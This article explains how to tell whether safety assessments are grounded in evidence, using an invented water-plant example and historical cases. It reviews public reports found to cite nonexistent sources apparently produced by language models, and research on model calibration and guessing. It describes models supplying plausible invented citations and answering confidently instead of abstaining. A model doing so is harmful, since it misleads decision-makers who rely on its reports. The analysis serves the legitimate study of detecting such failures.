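# Detecting confident but ungrounded AI-written safety assessments

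## What makes a safety assessment grounded?

A safety assessment is a written judgment of how dangerous or secure something is, which someone will use to make a decision. Examples include the hazard analysis of a chemical plant, a cyber-threat report, a security audit, and the risk report that an AI company writes before it releases a model. Engineers, consultants, analysts and civil servants write them for people who must decide, for example, whether a reactor may start up, a hospital should buy a device, or a fleet of aircraft may keep flying.

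The most formal kind of safety assessment is the safety case, or assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which test results, specifications and simulations support narrow claims, which in turn support a single claim about the whole system. The organisation that builds the system writes and reviews the case, and a certification authority then accepts it or sends it back, usually before anyone may use the system. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up judging the case's presentation rather than its argument.

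Language models now draft documents of all these kinds, and wrong references have already turned up in a threat report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Whether a person or a model wrote an assessment, its readers need to know if the conclusion is based on evidence. A claim is *grounded* when a reader can trace it to evidence that exists, that the writer consulted, and that supports the claim at the strength stated.

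### Four tests, on one example

This invented assessment is for a town that wants to know whether its water-treatment plant can run at night without staff, with an automatic controller regulating the chlorine.

> The controller adds chlorine to the drinking water and stops the dosing pump when the chlorine level passes 4 milligrams per litre (*claim*). In the manufacturer's bench test, Test Report 14, the cut-off worked in all 200 trials (*evidence*). The cut-off will therefore protect the town from an overdose (*inference*). A firewall separates the controller from the internet (*claim*). A security firm spent five days in March trying to get through it and failed (*evidence*). An outsider therefore cannot change the dose (*inference*). The plant can safely run overnight with nobody on site (*conclusion*).

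The conclusion depends on some of these statements more than others. It would still hold if the security firm had done its work in April instead of March, but not if the cut-off didn't work, so the statement about the cut-off is a *decisive claim*.

**Existence.** A grounded assessment cites sources that exist. If an assessment cites Test Report 14 for its figure of 200 trials, but the manufacturer's reports stop at number 11, the figure is unsupported, however plausible it sounds.

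An assessment can cite a report that exists and still fail the test of **support**. The report may describe only 20 trials, or 200 trials of the pump's flow rate in which nobody triggered the cut-off. A reviewer would have to open the report to find this out.

**Inference.** Suppose the report does record 200 successes in 200 trials of the cut-off, which the manufacturer ran on a bench with a clean sensor. Sensors in a working plant gather scale, and a scaled sensor may read 2 milligrams when the water holds 5, so the pump would keep running. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. The word "will" is too strong even for a clean sensor on a bench, because a cut-off that fails in 1.5% of trials would still pass 200 in a row about one time in twenty. The firewall paragraph has the same weakness. One firm failed to break in over five days, but its test did not cover an infected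 laptop that a technician plugs in behind the firewall.

**Completeness.** Suppose the operator cleans the sensor every week, the writer replaces "will" with a measured failure rate, and the plant bans outside laptops. Each sentence is now true and has good evidence behind it, but the two paragraphs still omit what happens when the cut-off works. The pump stops, no more chlorine goes in, and untreated water flows to the town until the morning shift arrives. Somebody would notice on a staffed night, but the town is asking about unstaffed nights, so this hazard should settle the question.

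Existence, support and inference apply to one claim at a time, while completeness applies to the whole document. Completeness also requires judgement, because every assessment leaves out nearly everything. An omission is a failure if including the missing information would have changed the decision.

### True, well written, human

A claim can be true without being grounded. A writer who never opened Test Report 14 might guess "all 200 trials" and be right, but the reader would have no reason to trust the writer's next guess. A grounded claim can also be false. If the test laboratory's instruments were faulty, a writer could follow the evidence carefully and still reach a false conclusion. Groundedness is still what the reader of a safety assessment needs to check, because they usually have to decide before anyone can find out whether the conclusion is true.

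A safety assessment can be well written without being grounded. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk to safety and security engineers, Robin Bloomfield (2025) asked his audience why he had preferred the "worse" of the safety reports he had read. Much of the talk is about understanding. A safety case can record what its writers came to understand about a system, or it can be merely a document that somebody had to produce, and either kind can be well written.

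Either a person or a model can write a grounded safety assessment. A model's claim is grounded if it quotes a real test report accurately and draws a modest conclusion from it. People have also been filing ungrounded assessments for decades.

### Counting errors

An *inserted error* is a false or altered statement that a reviewer can point to in the text, such as "200 trials" where the report has 20. An *omission* is something that should be in the document but is not, like the untreated water. Williams (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between errors of commission and errors of omission, in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules for AI-assisted legal filings. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but Williams argues that nothing in the draft reveals a missing precedent, so the only way to find it is to do the research again. That is slightly too strong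 for engineering, where a reviewer can often check a document against a list of hazards from similar plants, although the list has to come from outside the document.

Three numbers describe how well a check works. Suppose the water plant's full assessment contains 50 statements, 10 of which are wrong, and a reviewer flags 12 statements. Eight of the flagged statements are wrong and four are correct.

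| Measure | Meaning | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real errors that the check finds | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of sound items that the check wrongly flags | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are real errors | 8 of 12 | 67% |

Precision depends heavily on the proportion of statements that are wrong. Suppose the same reviewer checks a document of 500 statements, again with 10 wrong, at the same recall and false positive rate. The reviewer still finds 8 errors but now raises 49 false alarms, so precision drops to 14%.

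These measures work poorly for omissions. If the assessment also lacks five important hazards and the reviewer notices one, recall on omissions is 20%, and recall over both kinds of error is 9 of 15, or 60%. Calculating either figure requires already knowing about all five hazards. Omissions have no false positive rate, because nobody can count the things a writer was right to leave out. Williams points to a related difference between checking a draft and the document searches that lawyers run before a trial, where the collection is fixed and the denominator is known. Researchers can supply a denominator by planting errors in a document and counting how many a reviewer finds, but if they plant only false statements, the result doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds omissions.

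### Ungrounded assessments before language models

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the sociologist Lee Clarke, who had been studying plans for nuclear war, examined the plans for oil spills. He found that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large spill. He called the oil industry's plans "fantasy documents", a phrase that became central to his book *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued there that such plans have no chance of working and serve as rhetoric to reassure the public, and the organisations themselves, that someone is in control.

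*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010) gives the figures from one Alaskan plan for a spill of 4,000 barrels. Skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a total of more than 60% of the oil. Clarke would count 20% as a success, and by his account no response to a spill on open water had ever achieved that. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills on sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them with little change to a very large spill. The precise figures made this faulty inference harder to see.

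Clarke wrote that essay while oil was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico from a BP well, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had killed 11 people. Congress had asked five oil companies for their Gulf spill plans, and the House Subcommittee on Energy and Environment's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010), the transcript of the hearing that followed, describes them. Each plan ran to more than 500 pages. One contractor had written all five, and the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, put the overlap at 90%. Four of them discussed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Three listed a telephone number for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, four years before BP filed its plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* (2010) reported that BP's plan also gave wrong numbers for several other specialists and out-of-service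 numbers for two of the offices that deal with stranded marine mammals.

Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the subcommittee that the walruses were an embarrassment, but that they came from a broader study of marine mammals that companies used to prepare regional plans. This defence is better than it sounds, because the study existed and presumably did cover walruses, though it did not apply to the Gulf. The walruses also did no harm. Deleting them and correcting every telephone number would not have made the plans any more useful when the well blew out.

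The serious failure was an omission. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from an association of public employees, complained that BP's plan had no information on coping with a deep-water blowout and that the federal government had approved it anyway. At the hearing, Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said of the five plans, "On paper they are very impressive." He read out BP's provision for a leak that nobody could shut off, which was to activate the plan and "assemble a team of technical experts". ExxonMobil's plan had the same sentence with the company's name changed. BP had also written that it could handle 250,000 barrels a day, but on the day of the hearing it was capturing about 15,000 from a leak that by then might have been 40,000.

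The mention of walruses was still a useful sign that nobody had read the page with the Gulf in mind. A reviewer who noticed it had good reason to distrust the rest of the document.

In the third case, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, most probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct, and 14 people died. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Everyone involved had assumed that an aircraft that had flown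 for 30 years was safe anyway, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73, the fire hazard at the hot duct. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". BAE's reports showed the hazard's status, but QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

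In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that military safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, had drifted into "paper safety". He said consultants padded them to justify an invoice and to give them a "thud factor", while auditors checked whether the process had been followed but not the substance. He also pointed out that the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases.

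### What cheap drafting changes

Length and polish were never good evidence of work, but a long safety assessment used to take time or money to produce. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Nimrod Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. A reader could at least infer that someone had spent weeks on the subject, or had paid a contractor who had once done so. A language model can produce 500 pages in minutes whether or not anyone has looked at the plant, so readers can no longer make that inference.

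Drafting with AI probably removes some of the obvious signs of copying, such as the walruses in the Gulf of Mexico plans, which showed that people had reused text without adapting it. A model that drafts a Gulf plan will most likely list Gulf species, but its paragraph on blowouts may be just as empty as the one in the copied plans. Bloomfield described the new tools as "articulate and persuasive", and listed reduced scrutiny among the drawbacks he saw when he used two of them to look for weaknesses in a safety argument.

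He dwelt most on the change for the writer. People struggle to write safety cases, and he suggested that some of the struggle is useful because it is how they come to understand the system. His experiments were too small to settle this hypothesis, but the Nimrod history fits it. The crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best had no part in its safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew there was one. In the water-treatment example, a writer who had to go to the plant and ask the night operator how the controller works would have had a fair chance of learning what happens when the pump stops.

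## Where have ungrounded AI-written assessments reached decision-makers?

Between May 2025 and June 2026, public bodies in Europe, Africa, North America and Australia published at least seven documents that cited nonexistent sources. Only three are strictly safety assessments: two ENISA threat reports and a White House report on children's health. The others are policy papers and consultants' reviews, which were also presented as a basis for decisions.

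### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA surveys cyber threats to the European Union every year for security policymakers and network defenders. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) came out in October and draws on 4,875 incidents. A second report, on threats to public administration, followed in November.

Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, two security researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, reviewed both reports, according to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*. Many passages seemed inconclusive to them, so they clicked on the links in the footnotes and found that the links didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong, according to Der Spiegel figures cited in heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

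The wording of the addresses was better evidence than the fact that the links were dead, because websites often move their pages. One address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name APT29. Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard, so if Microsoft had merely moved the page, the old address would probably have contained "Midnight Blizzard". A language model composes an address from what such addresses usually look like, and could easily use APT29 instead.

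ENISA's footnotes matter more than most because the agency does not itself determine which country is behind an attack. Boutemeur and colleagues wrote that they rely for this solely on national authorities and trusted security companies, "all referenced accordingly". A reader who follows such a reference and finds nothing cannot tell whether the company ever blamed that country. Boutemeur and colleagues also thanked three European networks of specialists for their "feedback and validation", and aviation, finance and rail bodies for comments, but none of these groups caught the bad links.

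ENISA told Der Spiegel that it took responsibility for "deficiencies". It blamed "human errors" and said it had let AI make "minor editorial revisions", which neither report had disclosed. This explanation doesn't settle whether the claim had a source. An analyst may have read a real Microsoft page, and a model may then have garbled its address while editing. In that case the claim was grounded, and only the link needs correcting. But if a model wrote both the sentence and the link, there may never have been a source, and someone has to check the sentence before giving it a new footnote.

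The corrected editions don't show which of these happened. The log at the back of the main report has only two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read "References edited". On the web page of the second report, ENISA (2025) added a notice, dated 9 January 2026, about "some broken links and typos". ENISA did not list the changed references in either place, or state whether anyone had rechecked the sentences they supported. The methodology chapter of the corrected main report still has nothing about drafting with AI.

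### A withdrawn policy and a corrected health report

South Africa's government responded much more strongly to a similar fault, withdrawing its draft national AI policy after journalists found problems with at least six of the 67 academic citations, according to Stanford CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. That is about 9%, not far above the rate in the ENISA report. A draft is easier to withdraw than a finished report because nobody has acted on it yet, and withdrawing it lets its writers reconsider the claims as well as the citations.

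The White House published its "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment in May 2025. A commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had written it to explain why so many American children have chronic illnesses, and the government meant to base a strategy on it. Within days, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The assessment named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as lead author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, but she told NOTUS that she had not written it. The Washington Post then found references that appeared to be AI-generated, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now*. Some of the web addresses in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software inserts when it cites a page.

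NOTUS also asked researchers whose papers did exist whether the commission had described their work correctly. One sleep researcher replied that the commission had cited her study of college students as evidence about children and had named the wrong journal, errors that a check for dead links would not have caught.

The White House press secretary referred to "formatting issues". The health department replaced the faulty references and said the substance of the assessment was unchanged.

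### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. The review cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He then found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

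The government published a corrected version in October, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department that commissioned the review said its substance and recommendations stood. Rudge noticed that Deloitte had sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, and took this as a sign that the claim had never been based on any particular source. He may be wrong in some cases, since a careful editor might add sources to a questioned claim, but an author who had read one good source would normally just cite that one.

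The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health service staffing plan, which the province published in May 2025. That November, a local news outlet, The Independent, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte said that it stood by its recommendations and that AI had not written the plan, but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". This most naturally suggests that the consultants already had their claim and then asked a model for something to cite. That is a worse admission than careless editing, because a source found afterwards cannot have been the reason for the claim.

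### The teen pregnancy ruling

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the terms of its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to require every grantee to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body functions. The grant notices had seven footnotes on the subject. Two counties and two sex education organisations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked all seven footnotes and reported the results in a sworn declaration.

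Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that Talmor found two of the articles did not exist. Three more were chimeric references, meaning invented references made partly from the details of real publications. Their authors were real and their titles resembled those of papers the authors had published elsewhere, but the journals had never published the articles. Talmor tracked down the papers that HHS might have meant, and they did not support its claims. For instance, HHS had made a point about adolescents' sexual decisions, but the nearest real paper was about infection rates among adults with several partners. She did not challenge the remaining two footnotes.

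Judge Christopher Cooper addressed the point in his opinion of 19 August. Crosscheck quotes page 46, where he wrote of studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The remark describes what the citations look like and is not a finding that HHS used AI.

The footnotes were only part of the reason HHS lost at this stage of the case. In a passage published by Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, Cooper called the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" because HHS had not explained the criteria it imposed. He added that teaching teenagers to avoid pregnancy without discussing unprotected sex and its alternatives seemed to defy common sense and the scientific evidence.

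The claim that body literacy works was nonetheless decisive, because Congress reserves three quarters of the programme's money for methods that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. HHS had conceded in its notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", so there was little chance of finding such an evaluation. Crosscheck argues that the fabrications appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. That fits this case well, although Crosscheck exaggerates when it writes that five of the seven footnotes "were not real", since three could be traced to recognisable papers.

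In its *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), Hennepin County argued that HHS "hardly" defended the policy on its merits. It said the department raised procedural objections and promised that a later look at the record would show that it had reasoned properly. Cooper (2026), in his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from implementing the policy until his final ruling. K-12 Dive reported that he did not restore the grants HHS had already ended, because he was unsure that his court had the power to. By July the plaintiffs were laying off experienced staff and starting to dismantle their programmes.

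### When only the footnotes change

| Document | Faulty references reported | Who found them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, two threat reports | 26 of 492 in one report | University researchers | References |
| South Africa, draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | Journalists | Government withdrew the draft |
| White House, children's health | At least 7 of 522 | Journalists | References |
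| Deloitte, Australian welfare review | Up to 20 errors of all kinds | A legal academic | References, disclosure, part of the fee |
| Deloitte, Canadian health staffing plan | At least 4 | Journalists | References |
| HHS, teen pregnancy grants | 5 of 7 | Opposing lawyer | Judge suspended the policy |

ENISA, the White House and Deloitte all corrected their references and kept their conclusions. This can be reasonable. For example, ENISA's figure of about 60% for attacks that begin with phishing comes from its own collection of incidents, so a wrong link to Microsoft does not affect it. A long report also contains many references that support nothing important. An issuer could show that its errors were harmless by printing each faulty reference beside the sentence it had supported, with a note on whether that sentence still holds and what depends on it, but ENISA's two-line log gives far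 less detail.

In January 2025, an American court heard the same defence from an individual, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock. He had given expert evidence in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about the dangers of AI, and the other side discovered that AI had invented some of his citations. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that he explained how the errors had come about and stood by his points, "even those that are supported by fake citations". Judge Laura Provinzino excluded his declaration anyway. Hancock is an expert on the subject and may well have been right on every point, but the court couldn't check his memory, only his citations.

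### What this record leaves out

Outsiders found the errors in all of these documents after publication, and found nearly all of them through the references, which are the easiest part of a document to check. Anyone with a browser can try a link, and software can now do much of this checking. But establishing that a real source doesn't support a claim takes an expert, and often days of reading.

This distorts the picture of what usually goes wrong. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 80 published assessments are ungrounded, 20 because they cite invented works and 60 because they cite real works that don't support their claims. If outsiders catch half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second, the public record will contain 10 cases of invented references and 3 of unsupported claims. Invention will look like the main problem, though it accounts for only a quarter of the ungrounded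 assessments. Nobody knows the real numbers, but outsiders surely catch invented references more often than unsupported claims.

In the two American cases, people found unsupported claims mainly because invented references had made them suspicious enough to keep checking. NOTUS asked real authors about their work, and Talmor looked for the real papers whose titles the citations nearly matched. If HHS had cited seven real papers that were just as irrelevant, a lawsuit might still have exposed the problem because the plaintiffs had a strong reason to read them, but few reports have such motivated readers.

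None of the seven documents first drew attention because somebody noticed a missing hazard. The teen pregnancy case came closest, because the plaintiffs argued that HHS had failed to consider important aspects of the problem. US administrative law lets a court strike down a policy on that ground, so the lawyers had a reason to look for omissions, but readers of a threat report usually don't.

The known cases also come almost entirely from documents that anyone can download. A hazard analysis for a chemical plant normally stays with the operator, its contractors and the regulator, so outside academics don't get the chance to check its links. The faults in the Nimrod safety case became public through an inquiry into 14 deaths. The lack of known cases in engineering therefore doesn't show that engineers' AI-drafted assessments are better grounded than ENISA's.

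Outsiders cannot check much of the work behind even a public report. ENISA collected its incidents partly from anonymised information shared by member states, and its analysts assigned each incident to an economic sector. If a model had helped assign the sectors and made mistakes, readers could not have found them from the published text.

### Did a machine make the error?

The evidence that AI produced these errors is much stronger in some cases than in others. Deloitte admitted using AI in both countries. Web addresses in the children's health report contained OpenAI's tag, which shows that somebody used OpenAI's software to find or format sources, but not that the software wrote the text. ENISA admitted using AI for some editing, but the Microsoft address suggests that a model did more than that. For the HHS notices, the evidence is a judge's comment about a typical pattern.

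A false citation does not by itself prove that AI wrote the text. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases had come from, but said that she had not used generative AI for that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide how the citations had arisen, because a lawyer has to verify them in any case.

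Her denial doesn't prove that AI played no part. Earlier in 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a divorce appeal whose brief was full of nonexistent and inaccurate citations. According to Divorce.law, which summarises local news reports, 57 of the 63 citations were defective, and the lawyer at first denied using AI but later retracted the denial.

The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless entered *State v. Smith* in its public tracker of AI failures and listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. Its own rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. According to Newsroom America, a model-based check must produce an exact quotation from the judgment before a case is added, although editors can also add entries by hand. The judgment was real and the entry summarized it accurately, including the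 lawyer's denial, but neither supported the classification. Talmor found the same kind of error when she read the papers cited in HHS's footnotes.

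## Why do models sound sure, and does their confidence mean anything?

The wording of ENISA's report did not distinguish its 26 faulty footnotes from the other 466. An analyst who could not find a source might write "source not found", but a language model often supplies a plausible one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this behaviour to how companies train and grade models.

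### How training rewards a guess

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns in a very large collection of text. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern determines a stranger's birthday or the number of a test report. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make errors on such facts even if its training text contains no errors.

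Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. A model gives every possible statement a probability, so anyone can use it to sort valid statements from invalid ones by setting a threshold and calling everything above it valid. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only sort the dates into right and wrong by chance, so it makes errors about half the time when sorting and close to 100% of the time when writing. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it learned from.

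In the second stage, post-training, companies turn this raw model into an assistant and judge their progress by benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with an invented detail.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about how many trials Test Report 14 describes. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing scores 0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would score better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. For *t* = 0.75, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Their text mistakenly gives 2.) The 60% guess would then score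 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining would be better.

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But if a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 3, o4-mini would score −201 on a hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56.

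Simple arithmetic shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing. It is harder to establish whether scoring is the main reason models guess, because that depends on how companies choose what to train for, and Kalai and colleagues did not train two models under different scoring rules to compare them. But the newer OpenAI model shows that a company can train a model to decline to answer half the time, even while most benchmarks still penalize declining.

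A safety assessment creates a similar incentive. If the template asks for the number of trials, every reader will notice a blank, but only a reader who opens the test report will notice a wrong number. Letting the model search for sources helps, but a guess still looks better than a blank when the search finds nothing. Small error rates also add up in a long document. If each of 50 statements independently had a 98% chance of being right, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was false.

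### Measuring confidence

A writer's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the writer is right. Let *C* be the confidence stated for a claim, and let *Z* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Perfect calibration means that, for every level of confidence *c* that the writer uses,

Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*

so that 90% of the statements made with 90% confidence are true. Here are ten invented statements about the water-treatment plant, with the confidence that the writer gave each one and what an inspector later found.

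| Statement | Confidence | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off stops the pump at a reading of 4 mg | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The firewall blocks connections from the internet | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The controller has backup power | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The sensor stays accurate between cleanings | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| The alarm reaches the engineer on call | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The chlorine tank lasts three nights | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
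| Only staff can open the control cabinet | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The pump restarts after a power cut | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| The engineer can arrive within an hour | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Stored clean water would last until morning | 50% | No | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the statements by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

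ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of statements in group *b* and *N* is the total. Three of the four statements at 90% were true, two of the three at 70%, and one of the three at 50%. The gaps are 15, 3.3 and 16.7 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.12. A perfect score is 0.

The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

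Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)²

The last column of the table adds up to 2.26, so the Brier score is 0.226. Lower is better, and a writer who put 50% on everything would score 0.25. The false statement about the sensor accounts for more than a third of the total, because the writer was nearly certain of it.

Suppose a second writer gives all ten statements 60% confidence. Six are true, so the ECE is exactly 0. The 60% matches the average but doesn't help the town decide which statements to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. The Brier score partly reflects this problem, since the second writer gets 0.24, slightly worse than the first. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore adds a third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement got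 more confidence than a randomly chosen false one. With ties counted as half, the first writer's AUC is 0.69 and the second writer's is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

You can't tell much from a single report about whether its writer is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated writer who makes four statements at 90% confidence will still get at least one wrong 34% of the time. Judging calibration takes a long record of checked statements. Calibration also covers only the statements the writer makes, so a hazard the report leaves out does not affect any of these scores.

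### How well calibrated are recent models?

Researchers get such a record by asking models many questions with known answers. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

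Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Guessing at random among the four answers and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Nearly all its probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word questions. One human volunteer, who had the internet and a minute per question, scored 0.105. One person cannot represent people in general, but the result suggests that the best models' scores were respectable.

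Models do less well when they have to act on their confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of Kalai's argument published in Nature in 2026, reports an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The instructions stated how much credit a model would get for declining to answer. At settings equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

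GPT-5's standard setting got a good Brier score of 0.117 on ConfidenceBench, yet on SimpleQA the model answered far too often. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can give a fair probability when asked for one and still answer when it should hold back. Drafting a report is more like SimpleQA, because nobody asks for a probability after each sentence.

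*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures such as ECE miss many failures of this kind, especially when a model works as an agent and must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence or check a result. For example, a model drafting the water plant's assessment has to decide whether to open Test Report 14 or rely on a summary. It may never state its confidence in that decision, which leaves these measures without a confidence value to score.

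### Which confidence can a reader see?

Confidence is easiest to score when it is stated as a number, such as "90% confident". A phrase such as "highly unlikely" is vaguer, since one reader may take it to mean a 10% chance and another 1%. Tone covers everything else that makes a text sound sure, including flat statements, exact figures, technical vocabulary and the layout of an official report.

Researchers can also calculate a confidence score from the probabilities a model gave to its own words, if the company that runs it lets them. They disagree about whether this works better than asking the model how confident it is. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that the confidence stated by models trained on human feedback can be more reliable than their internal probabilities, but other experiments found that asking was less accurate. *Language Is an Insufficient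 Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that a stated number is only more generated text, from a model that has learned to imitate how people talk about certainty without learning how reliable those people are. This is a fair warning about an untested model, but it is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6, whose stated probabilities on ConfidenceBench were clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

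Readers of a finished report seldom see any of these numbers. They usually have only its wording and tone to judge by, and both depend partly on the request. If someone asks a model for a professional hazard analysis, the draft will sound like one whether or not the model had any evidence.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people read its explanations. For questions answered by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, they calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not the confidence score, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

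The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

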